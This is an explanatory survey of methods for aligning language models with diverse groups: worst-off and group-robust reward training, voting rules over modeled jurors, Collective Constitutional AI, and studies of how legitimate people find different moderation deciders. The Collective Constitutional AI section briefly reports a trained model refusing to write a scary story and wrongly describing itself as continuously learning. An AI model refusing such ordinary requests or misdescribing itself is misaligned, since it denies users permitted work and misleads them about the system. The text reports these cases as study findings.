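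Part of that 15-point gain probably comes from better data, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have been trained on equal numbers of annotators from each group. Ordinary training on equal numbers won 52% of the time, 8 points less than MaxMin-RLHF. On two other pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF beat equal-numbers training by only 1 to 3 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated all the annotators and also judged the results.

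Another weakness of the objective for judging harm is that it averages over all prompts before comparing groups. Suppose the minority's score is 1.0 on 95 of 100 prompts and −1.0 on the five that concern it. Its average is 0.90. If the majority's average is 0.80, the rule treats the majority as worst off and does nothing about those five prompts. A designer could prevent this by applying the rule separately to prompts about each group, but would need to identify which group each prompt is about, as Fleisig and colleagues' system does.

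### Why the highest loss differs from the lowest reward

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar idea to Direct Preference Optimization. (Their method shares the initials GRPO with the unrelated Group Relative Policy Optimization.) They minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

min over π of max over α of Σ_g α_g *L*_g(π)

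*L*_g is the average loss on group *g*'s comparisons, and the weights α_g add up to 1. The training algorithm moves the weights gradually:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the dataset and note its group.
2. Calculate the loss on it and divide by the group's share of the data, so that a small group doesn't fall behind merely because its comparisons come up less often.
3. Multiply the group's weight by *e* raised to the power of this number times a step size.
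4. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Update the model on the comparison, using the group's new weight and again correcting for its share of the data.

Suppose a majority supplies 80% of the comparisons and has a loss of 0.4, while a minority supplies 20% and has a loss of 1.0. Both weights start at 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. Ten draws will typically include eight majority comparisons and two minority ones. If the losses stay the same, the majority's weight is multiplied by *e*^(8 × 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.8), or *e*^0.4, and the minority's by *e*^(2 × 0.1 × 1.0 / 0.2), or *e*^1.0. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.35 and 0.65. The minority's weight keeps growing until its loss falls to the majority's level.

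A group's loss measures how badly the model predicts the group's choices, whereas its reward measures how much the group likes the responses. If a group's members split evenly over every pair of responses, its loss cannot fall below 0.69, while a group whose members agree 95% of the time can reach 0.20. The algorithm could keep adding weight to the divided group even though no training would help it. Careless annotators would attract weight for the same reason. The algorithm could also give too little weight to a group that is poorly served, since a model can accurately predict that a minority dislikes response A and still give A to everyone.

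Ramesh and colleagues also add the annotator's group to the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. The groups don't have to agree on one response, but improving the model's accuracy for one group can reduce it for another.

Their main experiment used opinion survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Compared with the same training without group weights, the robust version lowered the highest loss among the five countries and made the losses more equal. The answers came from real people, but the researchers took each country's most common answer as the preferred response, which removed the disagreement within each country.

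### When the minority supplies little data

A worst-off rule can protect a group only if that group's reward model is accurate. In another experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues had 80% of simulated annotators prefer positive film reviews and 20% prefer short ones. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (*SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025) repeated this experiment with smaller minorities and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority approached parity with the majority only when it made up at least roughly 20% of annotators.

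MaxMin-RLHF trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons, so how well a model represents its group depends more on the number of those comparisons than on their percentage of the total. For a small minority, 5% of a million comparisons may be enough. If a group has too few, a designer can recruit more of its members.

SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's comparisons to learn a small set of shared traits, such as brevity, and then learns how much weight each group gives each trait. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on film reviews, where the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted positive and fairly short ones, and on school math problems, where both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted detailed reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score. A model trained with the exact rewards scored 0.808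 on reviews and 0.415 on math.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better on reviews at every minority share, but on math it fell behind once the minority reached 15%. The math results are also erratic. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% one, although it had more of the minority's data. The reported margins of error, at most 0.004, are far too small to explain this drop, so they probably leave out variation between training runs.

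The researchers built a shared trait into both tasks. A coded insult that only its targets recognize is nearly the opposite case, because the majority's comparisons contain little information about it. Sharing data would then help least on the judgments for which the minority most needs its own reward model.

### Equal accuracy is a different aim

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train a reward model under the constraint that it serve all groups about equally well. In one version, the average probability that the model assigns to the response people chose must be nearly the same for every group. Training penalizes each violation and increases the penalty while the violation lasts.

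Suppose a designer can choose among three reward models. The first predicts 80% of the majority's choices and 60% of the minority's, the second 70% and 68%, and the third 65% and 65%. Strict equality selects the third, while a worst-off rule selects the second, which predicts both groups' choices more accurately than the third. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents the worst-off principle, which the philosopher John Rawls popularized, as an approach to group fairness that goes beyond parity. In practice, Choi and colleagues allow a small gap and minimize the overall error, which discourages making everyone equally badly off.

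They trained on PRISM, whose annotators belong to real demographic groups, and tested three small language models for reliance on stereotypes. On questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, a Gemma model's bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 under the constraint described above, and its accuracy barely changed (63.9% and 63.2%). The test doesn't measure whether members of the groups in the questions like the model's responses better.

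*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) aims to help people with rare preferences without making anyone else worse off. It trains a specialized reward model for each preference group, then trains one final model to reproduce the specialized models' judgments. On one dataset, accuracy for minority preferences rose from 31.5% with ordinary training to 74.5%, while accuracy for majority preferences stayed at about 79%. Giving the minority more weight in training instead resulted in 72.7% accuracy for minority preferences and 76.4% for majority preferences.

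This was possible because the final model uses each user's past choices and can score the same response differently for different people. In the example with A, B and C, a personalized assistant could give A to the majority and C to the minority. That works well for matters of taste, but if A insults the minority, showing it only to people who enjoy it doesn't remove the harm.

### How group boundaries change the outcome

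The worst-off rule uses one average score per group, so the result depends on who counts as a group. Suppose the minority's average of 0.4 for response B combines two very different opinions. One tenth of the minority, or 2% of the whole population, scores B at −3.0, and the rest score it at about 0.78. All members of the minority still score A at −1.0 and C at 1.0. The rule can then produce three different winners from the same scores, depending on how the groups are drawn.

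| Groups the designer defines | Lowest score for A | Lowest score for B | Lowest score for C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.04 | A |
| 80% and 20% | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | B |
| 80%, 18% and 2% | −1.0 | −3.0 | −0.2 | C |

With three groups, 2% of the population vetoes B, and the average score falls from 0.48 to 0.04. Those people may be the only ones who recognize a coded insult in B, which would justify the veto. They may also just have an unusual aversion to B or be exaggerating it, and the formula gives the same result in every case. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a related warning that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

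Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm groups annotators by their choices, so nobody has to draw the boundaries by hand. In their test, it sorted every simulated annotator correctly after four rounds, but the researchers had mixed two groups and told the algorithm to look for two. With real people, somebody has to choose the number of groups, and the table shows how much depends on that choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method doesn't require dividing people into groups. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each response, and training can aim to raise the low end of that range. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labeling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Using the bottom 1% of the range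 to score responses reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. The hidden difference was between two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method protects groups of people. Using the bottom 1% also makes the veto problem worse, because very few objectors can determine the score.

A third reply is to protect many overlapping groups at once, so that no single way of dividing people decides the outcome. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that limits, for every group on a list, how strongly the group's members could on average prefer any fixed alternative to what they receive. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so the list can be long, but it also grows in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest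 group.

They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single policy would have been 8% better than what the algorithm provided, and 28% better than what a method that ignores groups provided. Like the method by Zhao and colleagues, this one can give different people different results, which suits recommending coffee better than judging insults. It also still requires someone to write the list of groups.

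Designers can also weaken the veto directly. Ramesh and colleagues admit that their objective may be too conservative and offer a setting that trades worst-group performance against the average. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a family of voting rules with a similar setting, which gradually trades overall welfare for more protection of minorities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes maximizing total welfare while keeping everyone above a floor. A group then gets extra weight only until it reaches the floor, whereas under the worst-off rule it keeps that weight for as long as it is the worst off. All three proposals require someone to decide how much protection is enough.

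### Whether groups' scores can be compared

To find the worst-off group, the designer must compare scores across groups. Reward models trained separately on each group's comparisons of responses don't support this, because those comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's own scores. Adding 2.0 to all of the minority's scores in the first example doesn't change the predictions of what minority members would choose. But A now scores 1.0 for both groups, while B's lowest score is still 0.5, so the worst-off rule switches from B to A. The response with the highest weighted average would stay the same, since every response gains the same amount.

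The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret because it reflects how far a group's members agree. The gap is 2.94 if 95% prefer one response and 0.41 if 60% do, so a united group appears to feel more strongly than a divided one even if it cares much less.

The highest-loss rule doesn't depend on the arbitrary starting point of each group's scores, because a loss depends only on the gaps between scores. But it measures how well the model predicts a group's judgments, not how satisfied the group is. Another solution is to compare each group's score for a response with its own scores for the alternatives. One floor in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* requires that nobody be worse off than under a random model. In the example, a random choice among the three responses gives the majority an average of 0.43 and the minority 0.13. Only B scores above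 the average for both groups, and adding 2.0 to all the minority's scores doesn't change this.

Brodkey and colleagues likewise compare each group's welfare with the best that a single policy could achieve for that group. They also calculate how much can be lost because comparisons hide intensity. In the worst case, even with unlimited data, the best single policy is better than the learned one by a factor of

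(β / 2) × (*e*^β + 1) / (*e*^β − 1)

where β (unrelated to the penalty above) measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. The factor is about 1.3 when β is 2 and about 2.5 when β is 5. More reliable choices make the worst case worse, because someone who always picks the favorite gives no sign of how much it matters.

Asking for ratings instead of comparisons would provide some information about intensity, but groups may use the scale differently. In Kumar and colleagues' dataset, for example, Black annotators gave the same comments higher toxicity ratings than White annotators did. The ratings alone don't show whether Black annotators experienced more harm or used higher numbers for the same harm. A worst-off rule should respond to a difference in harm, but the designer should subtract a difference in scale use before comparing the groups.

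## Votes by modeled jurors and by the public

A ballot records only the order in which a juror ranks the options, so a vote avoids comparing one group's scores with another's. Like comparisons between options, ballots do not show how strongly people feel, and somebody still has to decide who votes, on what, and under which rule. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) has modeled jurors vote on a language model's possible responses. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), members of the US public voted on the rules for training a model.

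### Jurors as lists of weights

Freedman's jurors share a few scoring functions, and each juror is a short list of weights on them. If *v*ₖ(*i*) is the score that function *k* gives to response *i*, and *w*ₖ is the juror's weight on that function, the juror's overall score is

*R*(*i*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*i*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*i*) + … + *w*_K*v*_K(*i*)

An algorithm would normally learn the functions and weights together from many annotators' comparisons, but Freedman fixed six functions by hand for her demonstration. They score a response from −2 to 2 on how far it opposes or supports care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the responses, and two separate instances of the same model rated them.

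Freedman simulated the jurors from moral profiles that she specified by hand for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so no real people voted. A typical 16th-century traditionalist has weights of 0.5 for care, −1.0 for equality, 0.8 for proportionality, 0.8 for loyalty, 1.2 for authority and 1.2 for purity. The table shows how this juror and a typical 21st-century progressive score three of the ten answers on whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men.

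| Answer | 16th-century traditionalist | 21st-century progressive |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, without conditions | −4.0 | 5.1 |
| Extend the vote in steps to women who have earned it | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| No, because God set man over woman | 7.2 | −3.6 |

As with the shared text embedding in jury learning, no juror can object to a coded insult that none of the shared functions detects.

### Four voting rules and the problem of near-duplicates

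In the second stage, a language model writes a varied slate of candidate responses. Each juror's scores put them in order, and a voting rule picks the one that the user sees. Freedman compared four rules:

- Plurality picks the response with the most first places.
- Instant runoff repeatedly drops the response with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each juror's next choice.
- The Borda count, which pooled reward learning applies implicitly, gives a response one point for every response ranked below it.
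- Copeland's method picks the response that wins the most head-to-head majority contests.

Language models tend to produce clusters of similar responses, and some voting rules handle these badly. Suppose seven of twelve jurors prefer a mild joke to a refusal, and five prefer the refusal. If those are the only two candidates, all four rules pick the joke. But if the model offers two almost identical jokes, four of the seven may rank one first and three the other. Plurality then picks the refusal, which has five first-place votes to the jokes' four and three.

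Duplicates can also help the side with fewer jurors. If the slate contains one joke and two refusals, and every juror ranks the second refusal just below the first, the joke gets 14 Borda points, two from each of the seven jurors who prefer it. The first refusal gets 17, two from each of the other five jurors and one from each of the seven, so it wins although most jurors prefer the joke. Under these two rules, the language model that writes the slate can therefore change the outcome even if the jury stays the same.

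Instant runoff picks a joke in both cases, and Freedman made it her main rule because such duplicates cannot change its result. Copeland's method also picks a joke here, but duplicates can change its result when majority preferences form a cycle.

Freedman deliberately included near-duplicate answers on her slates, but they hardly test for vote splitting. Three of the ten answers on women's rights argue against those rights on religious grounds. The raters gave these three the same scores, except that one scored higher for loyalty. Every juror who values loyalty therefore ranks that one above the other two, and the votes don't split. Freedman also doesn't report a vote with the duplicates removed.

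### How the jury and the rule changed the winner

Each jury had 30 members, and Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times. A mixed jury had ten members from each century. These are the most frequent winners on women's rights, with the share of draws for the mixed jury.

| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | No | No | No | No |
| 20th century | In steps | In steps | In steps | In steps |
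| 21st century | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed | No (55%) | No (67%) | In steps (66%) | In steps (66%) |

Across all three questions, the four voting rules agreed in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three cases when the jury was mixed. The differences between centuries are weak evidence because, as Freedman acknowledges, the winners largely follow from the profiles she wrote. The effect of the voting rule is more informative, although it is based on only three questions.

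Most of the 16th-century jurors put the same answer first, while the others split their first choices among several answers. Plurality and instant runoff favor an answer with such a bloc behind it. The Borda count and Copeland's method favor the gradual answer, which few jurors rank near the bottom. A designer who chooses instant runoff because it resists duplicates may therefore give up a compromise that most jurors could accept.

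The winning answer also depended on the chance selection of jurors. On a question about marriage, the most frequent instant-runoff winner for mixed juries won only 41% of the draws, so a platform that convened one such jury would more often than not have given a different answer. Jury learning reduces the effect of chance by taking the median of 100 juries, and a platform could similarly use the most frequent winner over many draws.

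### Adding jurors as values change

In the third stage, new people answer a small set of comparisons, and the algorithm fits their weights while keeping the shared functions fixed. With 20 comparisons per simulated juror, the fitted weights ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. The test favored the algorithm because the simulated jurors judged by exactly the six functions it used.

Freedman proposes keeping only jurors recruited in the last ω periods. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, a juror recruited *j* periods ago represents values that are at most *j*δ out of date. Averaging over the whole window limits the error from stale jurors to

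(ω − 1) × δ / 2

With five yearly intakes and a drift of 0.1 per year, the limit is 0.2. A shorter window would lower this limit but leave fewer jurors, so the jury would represent the population less accurately. Errors in fitting each juror's weights add to the total.

The bound covers only changes that the old functions can express. If people come to care about something none of the functions measures, new weights cannot represent it, and the developer has to learn new functions.

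AI systems may also slow changes in their users' values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose personal assistants learn their values and in turn influence those values. An assistant that is slow to update pulls its user back toward the user's earlier values. New jurors recruited from such a population would partly reflect their assistants' outdated models of their values.

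### A thousand people write rules for a chatbot

Huang and colleagues started from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. For each prompt, a grader model chooses which of two responses better fits a principle, and these choices replace human judgments about which response is less harmful. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which organized the vote with Anthropic, argued that written principles make it easier for the public to understand and shape a model's behavior.

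The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and kept only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Participants used Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules. After 30 votes, they could add their own rules. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

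Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not fulfill, such as having the AI report illegal activity. The researchers then selected statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles.

### Consensus across clusters of voters

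To select statements, Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with statement *s*:

GAC(*s*) = ∏_g *P*(agree | *g*, *s*)

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each of two groups agree with it.

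| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All voters | GAC | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | No |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 3 | 99% | 74% | 90% | 0.73 | Yes |

Statement 1 has the support of five voters in six but fails because the smaller group is divided. The cut-off also depends on the number of groups, since 85% support in each of three groups would give a score of only 0.61. Although the cut-off is given to three decimals, the scores are not that precise. Statements received an average of at most 140 votes, about 50 of them from the smaller group, so chance could easily move a score by 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close to the cut-off.

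An algorithm mapped participants by their votes and divided them into two groups of people who voted alike, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid entries. Grouping people by votes avoids the ecological fallacy because it doesn't assume that women or Black people share a view. Participants also didn't have to reveal their identity to be grouped. The groups reflect disagreement about the rules themselves, whereas demographic groups may agree on them.

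But a rule can pass even when a demographic minority spread across the clusters opposes it. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of each cluster and unanimously rejects a rule that 90% of everyone else supports. Agreement in each cluster is 85.5%, the GAC is 0.73, and the rule passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is accurate for a minority like this one. Outsiders can't check whether this happened to racial minorities, because the recruitment company did not record race. Huang and colleagues also chose not to break down the votes by other traits, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups.

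Requiring broad agreement also removes the most contested questions. The researchers had seeded the vote with two rules, that AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities and that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. Neither is among the final principles, so the public's constitution leaves the model to resolve the conflict between them, which is the most important one in defining harm.

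### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the necessary information. The difference was largest for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the same experiment, calls the overall difference clear but small.

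| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo points come from people's choices between two models' responses, and a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the harmlessness difference as only just significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. The paper's table also labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, so the experiment doesn't clearly show which constitution people found safer.

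The public model matched Americans' answers to opinion surveys less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, following the public's principles on impartiality. People may want an assistant to behave differently from themselves, and training a model to imitate their opinions would not capture that preference.

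Participants never saw how a model would apply their rules. One principle favored the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement." When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model wrongly replied that it was designed to learn continuously. Its knowledge was fixed after training. Another principle favored the least scary response, and the model refused to write a scary story. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had tested how closely such a model follows each principle.

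### Public input since 2024

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) reports that the company used one result of the vote in its products by adding a principle about understanding and accessibility for people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were still those Anthropic had published in May 2023.

For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of a set of prompts. Mitchell Gordon, the lead author of the jury learning study, was a core contributor. OpenAI compared people's rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. Disagreements were concentrated in political, sexual and graphic content and in criticism of conspiracy theories. Some of the agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training on human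 preferences.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company didn't ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

Anthropic has since collected opinions on a much larger scale. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on interviews in which an AI system asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the company's researchers use their findings to change Claude's behavior. But no voting rule connects the answers to a particular change, so an outsider cannot tell what the participants decided.

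### What an outsider can check

Freedman published her code, all the candidate responses and the jurors' profiles. Anyone can replace the jurors, add a duplicate response or count the same ballots under another voting rule, and see whether the winner changes. To allow the same check, a company using the method would have to release the candidate responses for every vote, and many of those would come from private conversations.

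Freedman's jurors are also easy to understand because their weights refer to ideas such as care and authority. She acknowledges that functions learned from data have no such names, so an outsider might see that a juror has a weight of 0.8 on the third function without knowing what it rewards.

Huang and colleagues published the anonymized votes, their code and the wording of both constitutions. A critic can look for badly reworded rules, change the cut-off, or divide the voters into three clusters to see which rules remain. But the published wording doesn't determine the model's behavior, because the grader model interprets each principle and chooses between principles that conflict. Checking that step would require participants to judge which of two responses follows the rule they voted for.

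## Which deciders the public accepts

Publishing votes and code lets critics check a platform's decisions, but most users will never look at the votes or code. They will notice that a comment has disappeared and learn, at most, who or what removed it. Perceived legitimacy is people's willingness to accept that decider's authority even when they dislike the decision. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from normative legitimacy, which concerns whether the authority is justified and which a survey can't measure.

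Public acceptance of a decider has practical value. Political scientists describe this support as a reservoir of goodwill that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. Pan and colleagues note that after the US Supreme Court decided the contested 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, people complied swiftly and the court's standing did not measurably suffer.

### Four deciders for the same Facebook posts

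Pan and colleagues recruited US Facebook users on Mechanical Turk and analyzed the answers of 93. They collected 58 real posts that might break Facebook's rules on hate speech, misinformation or inciting violence, and chose nine that had divided opinion in a preliminary survey. Each participant saw four posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of Facebook users. They assigned both the decisions and the deciders at random, which participants learned only afterwards.

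For each decision, participants said how satisfied they were with the way the decider had handled it, whether the decider could be trusted, whether it could be fair and impartial, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. Their five answers, each on a five-point scale, were added to give a score between 5 and 25.

Expert panels scored highest, 1.7 points above juries and 1.8 points above algorithms. Contractors scored between juries and experts, but did not differ significantly from any of the other three. The researchers had expected juries to score highest because jurors are independent of the platform and represent its users.

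Agreement with the decision mattered more than who made it. On a five-point scale of agreement, each step toward agreement raised the score by about 1.9 points, slightly more than replacing an algorithm with experts did. The difference between complete disagreement and complete agreement was about 7.4 points.

The researchers got consistent results when they analyzed each of the five questions separately, so the effect does not seem to depend on the one that asks about satisfaction with the decision. The experts could not have won approval by making better decisions, because every decision was determined by chance.

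At the end, participants named the most and least trustworthy and impartial deciders. Some named more than one.

| Decider | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, but a third trusted it least. Participants liked that an algorithm has no agenda of its own, but complained that it misses context and performs badly. About 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% worried that nobody would vet the jurors properly. The survey described the experts only briefly, and one participant asked what they were experts in, so the expert panel's lead may depend partly on the word "expert".

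### Supposing that the decision is wrong

For *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025), Martel, Berinsky and colleagues surveyed 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023. Each participant rated 20 hypothetical deciders, called "juries" in the survey, that decided whether online content was "harmfully misleading". Participants had to imagine that they disagreed with the decision.

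People who get the outcome they want have little reason to question who decided, so the right test of a decider is whether people accept it when they disagree with its decision. Every contested decision disappoints someone, and a platform needs acceptance from those people. Asking everyone to suppose they disagree also holds agreement with the decision constant. Agreement was the strongest influence in Pan and colleagues' study, and it could otherwise obscure differences between deciders.

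The weakness is that participants had to imagine the decision. Someone might picture an absurd blunder by an algorithm but a debatable judgment by a doctor, and then rate the algorithm lower because its mistake was worse. Pan and colleagues' participants, who reacted to specific decisions, also rated experts above algorithms. Agreeing with a decision raised the scores of all four deciders by similar amounts, so the ranking may be much the same among people who agree. But the study's 93 participants are too few to rule out moderate differences.

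Martel and colleagues randomly varied who served on a jury. Lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, who either had or had not passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Expert juries always had three members. Both kinds of jury either discussed the content or judged it independently. Participants answered five questions, adapted from Pan and colleagues, on a seven-point scale, and chose the jury they preferred from each pair.

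The table gives average ratings, where 4 is neutral. Unless noted otherwise, juries have three members who don't discuss the content, and lay jurors have taken no test.

| Decider | Rating |
|---|---|
| Representative jury of 30, with test and discussion | 4.21 |
| Domain experts, such as health professionals | 4.17 |
| Politically balanced jury of 30, with test and discussion | 4.15 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
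| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Domain experts scored only just above neutral, 1.2 points higher than an algorithm. The algorithm scored 0.2 points higher than a coin flip, and a small jury of users scored 0.2 points higher than the algorithm. Pan and colleagues also found little difference between algorithms and juries of users.

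Drawing three jurors from a nationally representative pool instead of from the platform's users raised the rating by 0.29 points, and balancing them politically raised it by 0.46. A knowledge test also raised the rating, as did enlarging the jury from 3 to 30 members, but juries of 3,000 rated no higher than juries of 30. Discussion added 0.16 points for domain experts and about as much for most other juries.

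With all three improvements, the representative jury matched domain experts who judged independently. Participants still rated experts who discussed the content slightly higher, at about 4.33. In the paired choices, though, they picked the improved representative jury 68% of the time and the experts who discussed the content 66% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

What people find reassuring doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Martel and colleagues point out that discussion improves some groups' judgments but not others'.

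### Where the parties differed

Democrats, Republicans and independents largely agreed in their ratings of lay juries, the algorithm, the company head and the coin flip. They differed mainly about experts. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still higher than small lay juries without a test or discussion.

The order changed once lay juries had all the improvements. Republicans then rated them above experts who discussed the content, while Democrats still preferred the experts. Independents rated the two about equally (4.01 and 3.98). A platform that chose between them by the overall average would miss this disagreement between the parties.

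Martel and colleagues suggest that Republicans object to who the experts are more than to expertise itself, because the knowledge test also raised Republicans' ratings of lay juries in general. However, the test made no detectable difference to their ratings of politically balanced juries.

### Weibo's user juries

Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, introduced real user juries in 2012. Zhao and Hu (2025), in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo’s Community-driven Content Moderation System*, analyzed eleven million cases from 2012 to 2021. The system worked like this:

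1. A user reported a post, and its author could submit a defense.
2. Weibo decided the case itself, dismissed it, ignored it or sent it to a jury.
3. For a jury case, Weibo drew several people at random from a pool of volunteers. Verified experts handled misinformation and appeals.
4. Each juror voted independently within 24 hours and wrote a short reason.
5. Weibo set the penalty. In verbal abuse cases, it usually deducted a point or two from the author's credit score, and often deleted the post.

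From 2012 to 2014, about 12% of cases went to juries, nearly all of them about verbal abuse or harassment. Jurors cast 84.5% of their votes for the side that had reported the post. They also put in less effort over time. Jurors gave "Decide." as the reason for more than 1.2 million votes, and during 2013 more and more of them entered only a space or a punctuation mark. Over the same period, the reporting side won a growing share of cases.

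Weibo controlled which cases the jurors saw. Excluding reports it ignored, it sent juries 2.3% of the cases with one reporting user and 37.8% of those with more than three. Few of the jury votes were close. Zhao and Hu suspect that Weibo used the votes to show popular support for verdicts that might cause discontent, so that users would not resist them. If so, the juries helped Weibo gain acceptance while it gave up little power.

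Weibo promised at the start to follow the jurors' verdicts, but it stopped using the juries in 2014, for reasons that remain unclear. When it revived them in 2021, it required members to accept its "unified management and instructions". Zhao and Hu cite a study by Fan and Zhang in which people considered juries procedurally fairer than existing moderation but reached no consensus on whether platforms should have to follow the votes.

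### What the sanctions changed

*The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation* estimated how jury verdicts on Weibo affected later behavior. Because Weibo drew jurors at random, some reported users faced lenient jurors and others faced strict ones. Comparing these users separates the effect of the votes from the effect of having written a worse post.

On average, sanctions from these committees led to a large but brief drop in the offensive terms that reported users posted. Women showed no such drop after sanctions from the largely male committees. This fits earlier research suggesting that people respond less to sanctions from outside their own group. But women may have used fewer offensive terms to begin with, which would leave less room for a drop. Comparing women judged by mostly male committees with women judged by mostly female ones would better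 test whether the committee's composition was responsible.

Automated moderation can change behavior even though people rate algorithms poorly. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) compared users whose content was removed by a bot, a moderator's personal account or a moderation team's account. Users whose content was removed by a bot complied most. They were also less likely to withdraw, by 7.2 percentage points compared with removal by a personal account and 8.5 points compared with removal by a team account. The study suggests that people experience a bot's decision as the application of a rule and a moderator's decision as a social judgment.

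Bots may handle the more clear-cut violations, although the difference persisted within each category. People can also comply with a decider without accepting its authority, as when a driver slows down for a speed camera but doesn't think cameras should decide who keeps a license.

### What carries over to modeled juries

Neither survey asked about jury learning. If people see it as a computer algorithm, the closest rating in Martel and colleagues' survey is 2.97. If a platform gets them to see it as a large representative jury, the rating could approach 4.21. How a platform describes jury learning might therefore affect acceptance as much as replacing an algorithm with domain experts would.

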